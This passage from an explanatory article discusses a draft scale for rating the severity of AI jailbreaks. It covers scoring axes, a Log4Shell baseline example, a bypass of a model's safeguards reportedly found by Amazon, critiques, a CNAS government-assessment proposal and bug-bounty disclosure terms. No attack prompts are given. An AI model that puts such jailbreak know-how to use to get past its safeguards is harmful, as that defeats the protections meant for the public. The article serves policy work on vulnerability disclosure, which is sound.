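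2. **Breadth.** A technique that works on many targets or types of attack scores higher. One that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
3. **Ease of weaponization.** Starting from someone who already knows the technique, the assessor considers how much effort and skill with language models it takes to produce a working attack. Less effort means a higher score.
4. **Discoverability.** A technique that is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be, gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0.
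5. **Initial level.** The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level.
6. **Adjustment.** The assessor may raise the level but not lower it. Reasons include an especially dangerous output, a weakness with no near-term remedy, and a combination with other known jailbreaks.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples. A public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4, and one that yields only a database attack found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

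The Amazon bypass's severity rating depends heavily on the first step, which scores capability gain. The bypass needed little skill with language models, so it would probably score high for ease of weaponization. But if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same things, its capability gain is 0 and none of its other scores count. If the government was right that the bypass gave access to some of Mythos's dangerous capabilities, the assessor would go on to the other three axes and could reach a high severity level.

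### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic illustrates the first step with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. It became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken an AI model that month and the model had found the flaw when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. The attacker would have had a way into a vast number of systems that nobody was yet defending.

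If a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell in the same code today, the capability gain is 0 because every scanner already detects the flaw. The jailbreak is therefore rated CJS-0, even though the model has done the same thing in both cases.

This is a sensible way to measure added risk, but a CJS level is incomplete without a date and a list of comparison tools. A jailbreak rated high in July could drop to informational by December if another company released a model that does the same thing without a bypass. A later assessor who gets a lower level might have found an error in the first assessment, or might be using a newer baseline.

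Comparison with other products can also hide a shared problem. Suppose five companies' models can all be jailbroken to help with the same serious attack. Each company could argue that its own jailbreak adds nothing because the other four models also help, even though attackers would lose that help if all five companies blocked it. The draft counts "comparable publicly deployed resources" as part of the baseline. An assessor would need to decide whether that includes a rival's model that helps only when jailbroken.

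### One jailbreak scored twice

The discoverability axis makes publication part of a jailbreak's severity. A hypothetical jailbreak might let a model write working exploits for several kinds of flaw, which other public tools cannot do. In this example, each axis runs from 0 to 4 and the high level starts at 10 points. These numbers are invented, except for the maximum of 4 for capability gain.

| Axis | Kept confidential by the finder | Prompt published |
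|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 3 |
| Breadth | 2 | 2 |
| Ease of weaponization | 2 | 2 |
| Discoverability | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 7 | 11 |
| Level in this example | Medium | High |

The model and the technique are the same in both columns. The higher score reflects an increase in risk, since anyone can now use the prompt. A researcher who publishes a jailbreak therefore raises its official severity, and a company that deals with the highest levels first would give less priority to researchers who report privately.

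The confidential score is valid only if nobody else knows the technique, which a finder can rarely check. If the suspicion about a Chinese-linked group was correct, Amazon's keeping the bypass secret would not have made it less available to that group. The draft also gives conflicting scores to a simple technique that a trusted reporter keeps secret, the full score because it is easy to find and 0 because it is confidential.

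Withholding the exact prompt may not keep a jailbreak's severity score low, because attackers may be able to rebuild a simple technique from a description. Publishing what the model found can lower the score, because a jailbreak helps an attacker less when the vulnerability it finds is already public and scanners can detect it, as with Log4Shell.

### Who should do the scoring

Resilient Cyber objects that companies would own and maintain the scale that rates their own models, and compares this to software vendors running their own vulnerability scoring system. The rule that discretion can only raise a level limits one kind of abuse, but it does not limit the assessor's judgement on each axis, and scoring capability gain as 0 instead of 1 is enough to end the assessment. The partners do not all have the same interests, since Amazon reported the bypass, but it has also invested at least $13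 billion in Anthropic.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who criticised companies for grading jailbreaks in secret, support the draft and want other developers to join. A published scale is better than an unpublished one, even if the provider applies it, because outsiders can identify the axis on which they disagree with the provider. They still need the evidence behind the score to check it.

CNAS, a Washington think tank, proposes that two US government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, assess reported attacks. They would reproduce each attack and variants of it, test them on models from across the industry, rate the risk and authorise public disclosure. The proposal's four axes for rating risk overlap with Anthropic's.

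| What the axis measures | Anthropic's draft | CNAS proposal |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous the unlocked output is | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request it works on | Breadth | Universality |
| How much effort an attack takes | Ease of weaponization | None |
| Whether it works in long conversations and agentic tasks | None | Depth |
| How many people can obtain it | Discoverability | Diffusion |

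This arrangement would have addressed the main weakness of the Fable 5 episode, which was that the company being judged ran the only published comparison. But the government was the other party to the dispute, and its agencies would also control when researchers could publish. An assessor independent of both the company and the government would be more credible. Resilient Cyber suggests OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance and is developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of the scoring project and so also has a conflict of interest.

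Resilient Cyber's other criticism is that the jailbreak draft lacks information about where a model is running. The same technique is a much smaller problem in a customer-service chatbot than in an agent that can change a company's live systems. The criticism draws on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. US agencies used CVSS scores for years to set repair deadlines, then switched to a method that also considers whether attackers are using a flaw and how exposed the affected system is.

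Anthropic's page still called the scale an early draft in late November 2026, the month in which the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own.

### Reporting a jailbreak after the suspension

When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it also opened its unpaid HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The programme requires no NDA and lets finders warn other affected companies. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, finders may also publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic. Another team could then try to replicate the jailbreak, which the biology bounty's terms largely prevent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure on Anthropic after the suspension, and want the HackerOne programme's terms to apply to other subjects.

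Anthropic has also promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for independent testing. A report to the company may therefore reach the officials who ordered the June shutdown. This could get a dangerous flaw fixed sooner, but it also gives a researcher who uses the model every day, or thinks the government overreacted in June, a new reason to keep a discovery private. Clear public criteria for suspending a model would weaken that reason. CNAS proposes responses that escalate with severity, from patching the jailbreak, to restricting access based on verified identity, to ending public access. In its June announcement, Anthropic committed to immediate action only for the most severe class of jailbreak, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid.
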